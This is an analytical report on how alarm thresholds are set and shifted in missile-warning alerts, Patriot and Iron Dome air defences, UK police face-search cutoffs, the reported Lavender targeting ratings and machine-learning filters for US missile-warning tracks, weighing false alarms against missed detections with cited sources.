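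The warning was both wrong and late. According to Jiji Press (2022), it went out after the time when officials had expected the missile to pass over. Hirokazu Matsuno, then chief cabinet secretary, said the government had sent it as quickly as possible, but that ministries were considering changes to the system.

The closest parallel to 2012 came exactly eleven years later, on 13 April 2023, when a missile vanished from Japanese radar immediately after detection. This time the government told residents of Hokkaido to take cover, then lifted the warning at 8:16 a.m., once it had better data on the trajectory. The Jerusalem Post quotes Matsuno defending the alert, saying the government "did not correct" it and had issued it to put citizens' safety first.

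Matsuno's defence was reasonable, since under the cost rule an alert can be right even when the missile falls elsewhere. But it would excuse any cancelled alert unless the government says how probable an impact must be before it sends one. A newspaper commentary republished by Asia News Network as *Concerns remain about Japan's emergency warning system* (2023) complained that officials had not explained the basis for the warning in detail.

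The government did the same in May 2024, when a North Korean satellite rocket disappeared over the Yellow Sea a few minutes after launch. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2024) said that the rocket might have landed on Japan or passed over it, so the government sent a J-Alert promptly and lifted it once it had ruled that out. In 2012 the government sent no J-Alert for a rocket that failed in much the same area. The new practice resembles the "assured" warning that American commanders chose for their troops, except that Japan's warnings go to whole prefectures of civilians.

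### What a cancelled alert costs

Warning early is worthwhile only if people keep responding. Suppose that 60% of those who heed an alert can reach shelter with six minutes' notice, but only 30% can with the three minutes left after waiting for confirmation. Early alerts then protect more people until cancellations have led half of those who would heed a confirmed alert to ignore early ones. That margin is wide, but it would narrow if alerts usually arrived too late to be useful, as in November 2022.

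Evidence on how residents have responded is weak. Arab News' *Japan stands by cancelled missile alert sent to millions of residents* (2023) reports that the Hokkaido warning led millions to take cover, but that figure probably counts everyone in the warned area, not only those who went indoors. Complaints from politicians and newspapers show that a cancelled alert is embarrassing, but not whether people ignore the next one. The behavior of the Marines who stopped going to bunkers in 1991 suggests that they might, but those Marines had been through far more alarms in a few weeks than most Japanese residents have in years. A better test would ask residents after each alert what they did in the first few minutes, and compare prefectures that had received cancelled alerts with those that had not.

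The clearest effect of a false alert in Japan was on officials. They announced the launch of 5 April 2009 after three minutes, but took 43 minutes to announce the next launch under the second confirmation rule, which they had adopted to avoid another apology.

The latest changes shorten needless alerts but do not change when alerts start. In a notice of 31 March 2026, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2026) divided J-Alert messages into those that tell people to shelter and those that lift that instruction. Officials can now lift a warning in some prefectures while keeping it in others, and can end it after a missile or its debris has landed, as soon as they confirm it is safe. A message that a missile has passed over Japan will now name the prefecture, so a repeat of the November 2022 mistake would be easier to spot. The notice, issued by a counsellor in the Cabinet Secretariat's crisis management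 office, does not specify how probable an impact must be before the first message goes out.

That first message still both announces the launch and tells people to take shelter, so the government cannot use J-Alert to report a launch without disrupting people's lives. It has to report harmless launches through other channels. Koga City tells its residents that J-Alert is for missiles that may land on or pass over Japanese territory, and that ships and aircraft get separate warnings about missiles heading for the waters beyond. On 20 August 2026 North Korea fired several ballistic missiles that flew about 320 km and landed near its own coast. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026) said the government had informed ships and aircraft in the area.

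## Patriot in 2003 and Iron Dome in 2018

A mistaken J-Alert sends people indoors for a few minutes, but in some air-defence systems a mistaken alarm can launch a missile, because the software classifies approaching objects and the crew has only seconds to overrule it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in this way. In 2018, Israel's Iron Dome fired interceptors at machine-gun bullets.

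Patriot entered service in the early 1980s as a defence against aircraft, but since the 1991 Gulf War the U.S. Army has used it mainly against short-range ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies the objects that its radar tracks. One class is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery itself. According to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no air-defence role in Iraq but could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Coalition aircraft were therefore safe from Patriot only if the computer did not classify them as missiles.

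### How a descending Tornado met the criteria

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, Royal Air Force Tornado bomber ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's board of inquiry, explains why a Patriot battery fired at it.

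The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ground station sends a radio challenge and a friendly aircraft automatically answers with a code. The Tornado's descent fitted the profile of an anti-radiation missile, and the aircraft did not answer. The board thought the aircraft's IFF equipment had most likely lost power, a fault the cockpit did not always display.

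The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They had no independent view of the object. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen.

The flight profile was easy to match because the programmed criteria were "very broad", covering the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

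The IFF check made matters worse because silence counted as evidence of an enemy. Unlike SAC's confirmation rule of June 1980, the check made the battery more likely to fire if a friendly aircraft had a fault. Silence was also weak evidence. The Defense Science Board's task force wrote that the encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Since a missile never replies, silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft if one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to reply, but only ten times as likely if one in ten fails.

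Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery had not loaded. The board counted the missing code as a contributory factor. But if a power failure silenced the Tornado's IFF altogether, the aircraft would not have answered in Mode 1 either, so loading the code would not have helped the battery identify it.

### One minute to decide

The board wrote that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, put the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army fitted the system to its operators. The board may have counted from the first symbol on the screen and Hawley from a later point, but neither explains their figure.

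The board thought that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was changing and the computer would have reclassified it. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide could have waited for a second look at the track. A crew with ten seconds might not have had time, and if the target had been a real missile, it would have kept coming while they waited.

The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats instead of Iraqi ones and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

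The rules of engagement allowed a battery to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, so once the computer had applied that label and the aircraft had failed to reply, the crew had permission to fire without any further check. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British board agreed, but it faulted the rules as "not robust enough" to protect a friendly aircraft from misclassification.

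The coroner at the airmen's inquest, Andrew Walker, was harsher. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that he called the deaths "entirely avoidable", criticised the placing of the battery so close to a busy flight path and said its crew had been inadequately trained. The board had described the same crew as "fully trained". Both descriptions can be correct, because the crew had met an Army standard that was too low.

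### Broad criteria in crowded skies

Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. According to the Defense Science Board's task force, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. Some 60 Patriot units were operating, so they had millions of chances to detect a friendly aircraft. The task force pointed out that with so many chances, even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shoot-down.

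If each sortie passed one battery on its way home and one aircraft in 100 failed to answer the IFF signal, then on about 410 flights the battery could have told the aircraft from a missile only by its flight profile. If the criteria for an anti-radiation missile matched one descent in 100, about four of those aircraft would have looked like anti-radiation missiles. Halving either the share of descents that matched or the IFF failure rate would have cut that to about two.

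Repairing the IFF equipment is a better remedy than narrowing the criteria. It reduces false alarms without causing any missed attacks, because a hostile missile cannot reply however well friendly equipment works. With narrower criteria, Patriot would ignore any missile outside them, including one that Iraq had bought without Western intelligence knowing.

The board was probably still right to want narrower criteria. If losing a battery and losing an aircraft are about equally bad, the broad criteria made sense only if an unexpected type of missile was more likely to appear than a friendly aircraft with a silent transponder and a descent that matched the criteria. That is hard to believe, because friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the war and neither official summary mentions Iraq firing any anti-radiation missiles.

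### Who had set the criteria

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament about the "wide classification criteria" programmed into Patriot, but the surviving accounts of his statement and the board's findings do not name the people who wrote the criteria. Because the criteria came with the software and covered missiles from all over the world, the Army's developers and their contractor most likely wrote them well before the war, for use anywhere.

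In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), a personal history of the system, an engineer at the prime contractor says that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile-defence system of the 1970s. In that mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Safeguard's designers expected to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where they had little reason to worry about friendly aircraft. Patriot worked much lower, where many aircraft flew. This firing logic was separate from the anti-radiation criteria, but both were used in Kuwait with assumptions suited to other conditions.

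According to Hawley's 2007 review, a series of operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and the information did not reach crew training or tactics. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Hawley had a stake in this account because he had warned the Army about overreliance on the automatic mode in 1992, but the Defense Science Board's task force reached similar conclusions. It found that the protocol was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, and that operators had learned to trust the software.

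McCarthy's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), suggests that battalion headquarters could have sent narrower criteria over the radio relay and the crew could have typed them in on the spot. If so, the battery was running on a default setting that nobody had changed, and the battalion shares responsibility for it. But McCarthy cites no source for this, and neither official summary mentions it.

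The RAF board made 12 recommendations, of which the Ministry of Defence published five. These included research into failures of the Tornado's IFF equipment and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should pass an IFF check after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every kind of IFF failure. None of the published recommendations was to narrow Patriot's criteria. The board had no authority over American software, and went no further than recommending that the American investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up on the American response.

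It is unclear whether the Army ever narrowed the anti-radiation criteria. Hawley describes "wide-ranging software fixes" in an upgrade that the Army tested in 2006, but does not say whether they covered these criteria. During the test, crews still made what Hawley called "all-too-frequent" friendly-fire errors like those of 2003.

### Launchers on standby

The first change came within days and did not alter the software. Commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The computer could still classify a target and try to engage it, but no missile would launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

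The order depended on everyone understanding what "ready" meant. Later, electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the Patriot missile neared the false target's expected position, it switched on its seeker, detected a U.S. Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

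An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, saying he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The standby order was also badly designed. It added a human decision at a step that people normally use for something else, so an officer could authorise a shot without realising it.

American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion. The criteria for ballistic missiles led to ten of them, nine against real missiles. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles led to the other, which was against the Tornado. Nine of the 11 shots were therefore justified, a far larger share than most warning systems achieve, and that might look acceptable under the cost rule. But the average hides a large difference between the two sets of criteria, and commanders could have restricted the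 second without changing the first.

After a Patriot battery shot down an F-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, forbade them to fire without specific permission from its controllers, even in self-defence. It accepted a greater risk of missing an attack to avoid shooting down another friendly aircraft. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the war. Patriot fired no more missiles, and by luck Iraq fired none that it needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

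The Defense Science Board's task force had recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would help only if they could use it. Hawley had come to doubt that people can watch an automated system for hours and then intervene correctly within seconds. He considered an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice. The Army changed its training to teach crews to question the computer's classification, but he did not think it had lengthened the training enough.

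### Machine-gun fire from Gaza

Iron Dome, in service since 2011, intercepts short-range rockets. Its computer estimates where each rocket will land, so crews can ignore those heading for open ground. On the night of 25 March 2018, the system misidentified machine-gun fire from the Gaza Strip as rockets heading towards Zikim, an Israeli community near the border. Hamas, which governed Gaza, was holding a large military exercise with live ammunition.

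Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reported that the army launched 10 interceptors, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, put the number at about 20. Each interceptor cost around $50,000. Sirens sounded in Sderot and the districts around Gaza shortly before midnight, and thousands of people ran to shelters.

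The next day Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who headed Israel's air defences, told reporters that there had been "neither a human nor technical error". The air force had reviewed the situation and made the system more sensitive because Palestinians were planning demonstrations in Gaza over the following weeks. Heavy machine-gun fire had then looked like a rocket launch. The Jewish Press quotes Haimovich as saying that the system "was and is over-sensitive", which suggests that nobody had lowered the setting yet.

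None of the reports names the officer who ordered the change. Haimovich said "we" when he described the assessments behind it, so the decision most likely came from his division or from officers just above it. There is no sign that a minister took part.

Nearly all of this comes from Haimovich, who was also to lead the air force's inquiry into the incident, according to BICOM, a British group that publishes briefings on Israel. Zitun, in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, reported on the day the inquiry began that it had found no error. A commander may well prefer to explain such an incident as the result of a deliberate setting rather than a malfunction. Still, Haimovich gave a specific reason for the change, and it was not especially flattering to admit that his own service had chosen a setting that fired at bullets. His account is probably true, but nobody outside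 the military seems to have checked it.

### Whether the higher sensitivity was justified

Under the cost rule, a higher chance of rocket fire justifies a lower threshold. But the unrest that makes rockets more likely also makes gunfire more likely. If both double, a doubtful signal is no more likely to be a rocket than before, so there is no reason to change the threshold. Haimovich did not say how the air force had weighed the two.

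He also told reporters that he would intercept some threats in routine times that he would leave alone in an emergency. The likely reason is that interceptors are scarcer in a war, which would outweigh the fact that real rockets are far more common then. By Ahronheim's figures, Israel had ten batteries, each with three or four launchers of 20 interceptors, or 600 to 800 ready to fire. Sunday's false alarm used about 1% to 3% of them, which the army had time to replace in peacetime. During a heavy bombardment, firing an interceptor at gunfire might leave none for a real rocket. Haimovich did not give this reason, and said he was not afraid of running out.

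Haimovich was less convincing when he said that money played no part in operational decisions. If a false alarm cost nothing, the cost rule would put the threshold at zero, and Iron Dome should fire at everything. He cannot have meant that, because he also said that the air force tries to balance sensitivity against false alarms and unneeded launches, and that "the tension is constant." False alarms also harm people. Some went into shock when the sirens sounded, and others may hesitate the next time. Gross raised the possibility of hesitation, but no one seems to have measured it.

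Once the system had raised the alarm, its operators had little chance to correct it. Haimovich said they had five seconds to decide because the range was only five kilometres, and he praised the battery commander's decision to fire as professional. The most important choice was the earlier one to raise the system's sensitivity, which somebody made with time to think.

The same was true of Patriot, except that the crew in Kuwait had inherited broad criteria and had no reason to suspect them. The Israeli air force knew how sensitive Iron Dome was and had chosen the setting specifically for Gaza. Haimovich said it treated the northern front differently. The British board had also wanted Patriot to have criteria for a particular theatre, but it wanted narrower ones, while the Israelis had loosened theirs. Because the Israeli setting was a local choice, a commander could explain it to reporters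 within a day and presumably reverse it once the demonstrations were over.

But a commander who has chosen a setting may also be slow to admit that it produced a false alarm. Haimovich still called the gunfire a serious threat to Zikim after the army had announced that there were no rockets. About two hours after the sirens, an Israeli tank shelled two Hamas positions in northern Gaza. The army said that it took any fire towards Israel seriously, but Gross suggested that it may have wrongly believed that the exercise was aimed at Israel. If so, the army had recognised that the system mistook gunfire for rockets, but retaliated because it still accepted the system's error about where the fire was heading.

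## Cutoffs moved in police face search and military target lists

After Iron Dome fired at machine-gun bullets, an Israeli general told reporters that the air force had made the system more sensitive. Armed forces have published very little about such changes to learned detectors, programs that work out from examples how to score a signal. Better evidence comes from two learned systems outside attack warning. British police chiefs raised the cutoff for matching faces in late 2024 and soon lowered it again. Israeli officers told a magazine in 2024 that the army had lowered the cutoff on Lavender, a program that rated people in Gaza as suspected militants.

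In both police face search and military target lists, a program turned uncertain evidence into a score, somebody chose the cutoff, and the people who used the results wanted more of them. The engineers and commanders of a learned warning detector would be in much the same position. The comparison is limited because neither system warns of an attack. A mistaken face match will not start a war, and police officers can take days to check it.

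### How a face search scores a stranger

British police can compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera, with about 19 million photographs of people held in custody. The program gives each pair of faces a similarity score, a number for how alike they look. A score of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance that the two pictures show the same person, and another company's program might give the same pair a quite different score. The program returns the photographs that score above the cutoff, highest score first.

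The Home Office, the British interior ministry, commissioned a test of this program, which the company Cognitec makes. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and mixed one picture of each into about 180,000 custody photographs. They then searched with other pictures of the same people. With no cutoff, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The researchers also ran 3,914 searches after removing the right person's picture, so anyone the program returned was the wrong person.

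| Cutoff | Right person returned | Stranger returned, all searches | Stranger returned, Black women | Stranger returned, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The second and third columns give five points on a detection curve. The last two columns show that a single cutoff can put different groups at different operating points. The program tends to give higher scores to pictures of two different Black women than to pictures of two different white women, so at any given cutoff it wrongly matches more pairs of Black women. The laboratory did not establish why the scores differ.

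At a cutoff of 0.80, Black women's searches returned a stranger about 100 times as often as white women's. At 0.70 the ratio was only about five, but the gap between the two rates was 57 percentage points, up from 10. The ratio of 100 is imprecise because the standard error for white women was as large as the rate itself.

Raising the cutoff can shift the inequality from false matches to missed matches. At 0.90, no search returned a stranger, but the program found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. At 0.85, it found the right person almost equally often for Black and white volunteers, and the differences in false matches were not statistically significant, so 0.85 was a good compromise on these pictures.

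Police could in principle equalise false match rates by setting a separate cutoff for each group. A rate of about 3% would require cutoffs of roughly 0.83 for Black women and 0.75 for white women. But officers would first have to classify an unknown person's race and sex from the picture, and a white woman's photograph would then count as a match on weaker evidence than a Black woman's.

The test is a weak guide to false matches in practice. The volunteers' faces were sharp and close to the camera, while many police pictures come from security cameras. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the laboratory's, so a stranger has many more chances to score highly. The laboratory used equal numbers of custody pictures from each group, but the police files are presumably unbalanced.

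### Raised and lowered

Police chiefs received the results in September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding of the journalism group Liberty Investigates and Boffey of the Guardian, draws on documents they obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. It reports that the council ordered a higher cutoff, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them little, and the council reversed the order the following month.

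The police inspectorate later examined the same episode. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which covers the inspectors' 2026 report, says the council told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the cutoff again later that month. The two accounts give different dates, but in both the higher cutoff was short-lived and ended because of police complaints.

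Police made 252,798 of these searches in 2024, or about 21,000 a month, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. At that volume, about 12,000 searches a month would return a possible match if the rate were 56%, and about 3,000 if it were 14%. An investigator would notice the difference, but it does not show how many real suspects the police missed because of the change.

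If police pictures behaved like the laboratory's, raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90 would have reduced the share of findable people the program found from 99% to 92%. Nearly all the lost results would have been the wrong people, and about three-quarters of the searches that returned somebody at 0.80 would have returned only the wrong people. But blurred pictures probably give real matches lower scores, in which case the higher cutoff would have discarded many of the right people too. The inspectors found that both false and successful matches fell, though Biometric Update does not report by how much.

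The council could have settled this by rerunning the searches from a few hundred solved cases at both cutoffs, but none of the published accounts mentions such a check. Instead, the council had a count of leads, which can include leads to the wrong person.

Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the council refused to say what cutoff police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the operational setting the program returned the right person in over 99% of test searches. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a cutoff of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches were most unequal. Secrecy is harder to justify here than in missile warning, because a suspect who knew the cutoff could hardly change his face to score below it.

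### Whether a low cutoff could be right

The police forces had a reasonable case. If officers check every result, a false match wastes a few minutes, while a missed match may leave a violent offender free. Strategic Air Command used a similar argument for starting its bombers' engines on doubtful warnings. The argument depends on later checks stopping a false match before it harms anyone.

The Home Office says that a trained operator and then an investigator compare the pictures by eye, and that they must look for other evidence before acting. The visual check is weaker because it uses the same two pictures as the program. The program has searched millions of photographs for the people who look most like the suspect, so the officer is choosing among lookalikes. Other evidence, such as a record of where the person was that day, is much closer to a second sensor.

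Biometric Update reports that the inspectors found investigators did not always look for it. A face match does not meet the legal standard for identifying someone, but roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. The inspectors could not establish whether the program's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. However, a police force may not recognise its own mistake, and a letter from a UK Parliament committee refers to allegations of wrongful arrest, one of them later than the laboratory's report. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, cites the case of a man held for nine hours.

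False matches are also spread unevenly across groups. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned at a cutoff of 0.70 if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as those police arrest. Black women made up about 1% of arrests but 9% of the people wrongly returned as the top match, while white men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of those wrongly returned. A stricter cutoff reduces false matches for everyone but increases the relative imbalance between groups.

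### Who could move the number

One chief constable sets the cutoff for every force on behalf of the council, according to *Police*, a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). The chief constable has to balance fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office bought the program and paid for the test, but it issues no guidance on the cutoff.

Knowledge of the problem spread slowly. The dates below come mainly from written answers by Jones and by another minister, Hanson (2025), in *Biometrics*.

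| Date | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The Home Office receives the first findings of possible bias |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learn of it |
| April 2025 | The Home Office receives the final report |
| Late November 2025 | The data regulator learns of it |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the results |

The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), therefore did not find out until about a year after the police had reversed the change. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Nobody outside government and the police could have objected to the reversal when it happened.

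The council wrote that the higher cutoff reduced bias by race, age and sex but badly reduced "operational effectiveness". This is a fuller record than survives for the Patriot criteria or the moon filter at Thule, but it weighed a percentage of lost leads against an unquantified harm. When a member of Parliament asked whether anyone had estimated the number of people misidentified because of the bias, Jones described the safeguards and gave no estimate. She also told Parliament in February 2026 that the Home Office had not set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications for live face recognition, which scans passers-by in the street (Jones 2026, *Police*).

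Investigators who wanted more leads had plenty of support. In the Home Office's *Letter to police on AI enabled facial recognition searches*, a minister urged forces to double their searches to more than 200,000 by May 2024 and said he was regularly reviewing progress with the council's leads. The legal duty on public bodies to consider equality was a counterweight, and had probably helped to get the cutoff raised. But the people most at risk did not know they were involved. Detectives see at once when a search returns nothing, while someone whose old custody photograph comes up by mistake will hear of it only if an officer calls.

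People tend to correct the errors they can see. Police notice when a face search returns no lead, which pushes the cutoff down. In peacetime, users of an attack warning system see only false alarms because there are no attacks to miss, so their complaints would tend to push the cutoff up. Someone would have to argue for keeping it low enough to detect a future attack.

A written rule can at least settle in advance who may lower the cutoff under such pressure. Suffolk Police's policy on live face recognition, quoted by PoliticsHome, keeps the cutoff at or above 0.55 where possible, but an authorising officer may go lower if there is a case for it, such as when looking for suspects just after a terrorist attack. That figure comes from a different program, so it cannot be compared with those above. The cost rule supports a lower cutoff in such an emergency, because a wanted person is more likely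 to be nearby and missing one would be worse. The quoted passage sets no lower limit.

### The replacement program

The Home Office has bought a new program from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in the laboratory's test the program found the right person every time and returned no strangers, for every group, across a wide range of cutoffs. It will probably do worse on police pictures, because the test pictures were so good that even the old program nearly always ranked the right person first. Someone may therefore still have to choose between more leads and fewer false matches.

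Ministers stress that the new program can run at settings with no statistically significant bias. The old program could also avoid such bias in false matches, at a setting of 0.85 or 0.90. The police knew this in 2024 but went back to a lower setting. The new program should make a fair setting much more practical, but a chief constable will still have to choose it.

In March 2026 Jones expected police trials in the coming months, and the inspectors want the national system in place by December 2027. The interim measures do not change the cutoff. The Home Office and the council have told the data regulator that they are relying on training, oversight reports and equality assessments, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

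### Lavender's ratings

The evidence about Lavender is much weaker, because it is mainly anonymous testimony. In *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a program that learned the characteristics of known militants and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

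One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that the army lowered its cutoff for attacks on days when too few people had a high enough rating, and that superiors constantly demanded more targets. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people, but its size changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the program also picked out police officers and civil defence workers.

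B. described two different changes. Lowering the cutoff adds people whom the program rates as less likely to be militants. Broadening the definition of a militant changes what the rating measures, so a police officer might score highly and count as a correct result. An auditor who looked only at the cutoff would miss the change in definition.

The Israeli army denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, and said its information systems were only tools for analysts. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If that is accurate, there was no rating cutoff of the kind B. described.

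The Guardian published a similar account on the same day, but it relied on the same six officers, whose testimony Abraham had shared, so it is not independent confirmation. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (December 2024). It reported that the army had used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days and turned to an unproven system that relied on artificial intelligence to find more. This supports B.'s account of a shortage but does not prove that anyone lowered Lavender's cutoff. The six officers' account is probably right in outline, because it is consistent and detailed and in places reflects badly on them. The size and dates of any changes remain unknown.

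According to the officers, the army estimated the program's errors by checking a sample of several hundred names by hand, and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army gave general approval to use the list. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. This check would not catch a male civilian whom the program had rated highly.

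A sample checked at one cutoff is also a poor guide to the error rate at a lower one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army lists 20,000 people, 90% of them militants, then lowers the cutoff and adds 17,000 more, 60% of them militants. The longer list contains 8,800 people who are not militants, or 24%, while an officer relying on the original sample would expect 3,700. To know the real figure, staff would have to check a new sample each time the cutoff changed, and check the added names separately. The published testimony mentions only the first sample.

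B. says the pressure for a lower cutoff came from commanders who wanted targets, but does not say who approved one or whether that person saw an estimate of the extra mistakes. The people on the list could not know their rating or dispute it, and the officers describe nobody whose job was to argue for a higher cutoff.

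## Learned detectors in missile warning

The U.S. Space Force has paid for a learned detector that sorts the signals reaching its missile-warning crews, who wanted fewer of them. Sodders (2023) writes in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an announcement from the command that buys the service's satellites, that crews track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event.

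Anita McCorvey, whose office maintains satellites already in service, won $3 million in a competition within the command for a program to remove most of the false alarms. The program examines dozens of features of each track (the path that software pieces together from successive detections) and sorts real tracks from false ones as they arrive. McCorvey said the competition had spared her the Pentagon's "arduous" budget cycle. The moon filter at Thule had also escaped that kind of review because it was cheap, but unlike the filter, McCorvey's program was proposed to senior officers.

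### What the Space Force has reported

In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the program removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. Crews would then examine a little under two tracks an hour instead of nine, with about 240 false tracks for each real one.

The announcement does not give the number of real tracks in the trial, which matters more than the total. If real and false tracks appeared in their usual proportions, only about 83 were real. A filter that discarded one real missile in 28 would still have about a 5% chance of passing such a test. To rule out a loss of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the testers would need about 3,000 real tracks. At the five or six real events a month that Sodders's figures imply, collecting them would take more than 40 years. (The six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift that Hayes mentions would supply 3,000 within months, so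 the two counts probably cover different things.)

Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that is unlikely to be a missile. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing the program, told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that the software would flag such a track but still show it to the operator. Sodders describes operators seeing fewer false events. If operators still see everything, the program cannot hide a missile, but it saves them less work. If it hides 80% of false tracks, more than 5,000 a month disappear, and if a missile is among them, no later stage can recover it. The software may hide the clearest false tracks and pass on the doubtful ones, which would fit both accounts.

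Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported that the program would enter operational use in 2025. The Space Force does not seem to have announced that it did. FORGE, a larger replacement for the satellites' ground software, entered service at Buckley on 23 September 2025. SciTec (2025), the contractor that wrote its data processing, says that "AI/ML throughout the stack" has made the system much more sensitive, able to detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". Space Operations Command's announcement mentions speed and accuracy but not machine learning. SciTec had just agreed to a takeover when it made its statement, so it had some reason to use fashionable terms.

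Neither announcement includes a false-alarm rate. Stengel said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so one contractor's software may accept fainter signals while another's removes the resulting false tracks. The system's operating point would then depend on both programs, and an official who reviewed only one could not tell how many missiles the two together would miss.

### Chinese work on false alarms

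China is building a similar warning network. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles in time to strike back before they land. Jamestown analysts Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom think China probably prefers technical remedies for false alarms to political or regulatory safeguards, which could slow a counterstrike. They infer this from published Chinese writing, and admit that nobody outside China can say with high confidence whether it requires two sensors to agree.

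Chinese experts' specific proposals are mostly technical. Three researchers proposed combining several scans and counting a return only if it falls inside a gate, the area where the target should be, based on earlier scans. Work at the air force's early-warning academy examined what misleads infrared satellites. A 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence found that their writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. A missed attack would be especially harmful to a country with a small nuclear force, so weighing that harm against the harm of a false alarm might well give China a lower threshold.

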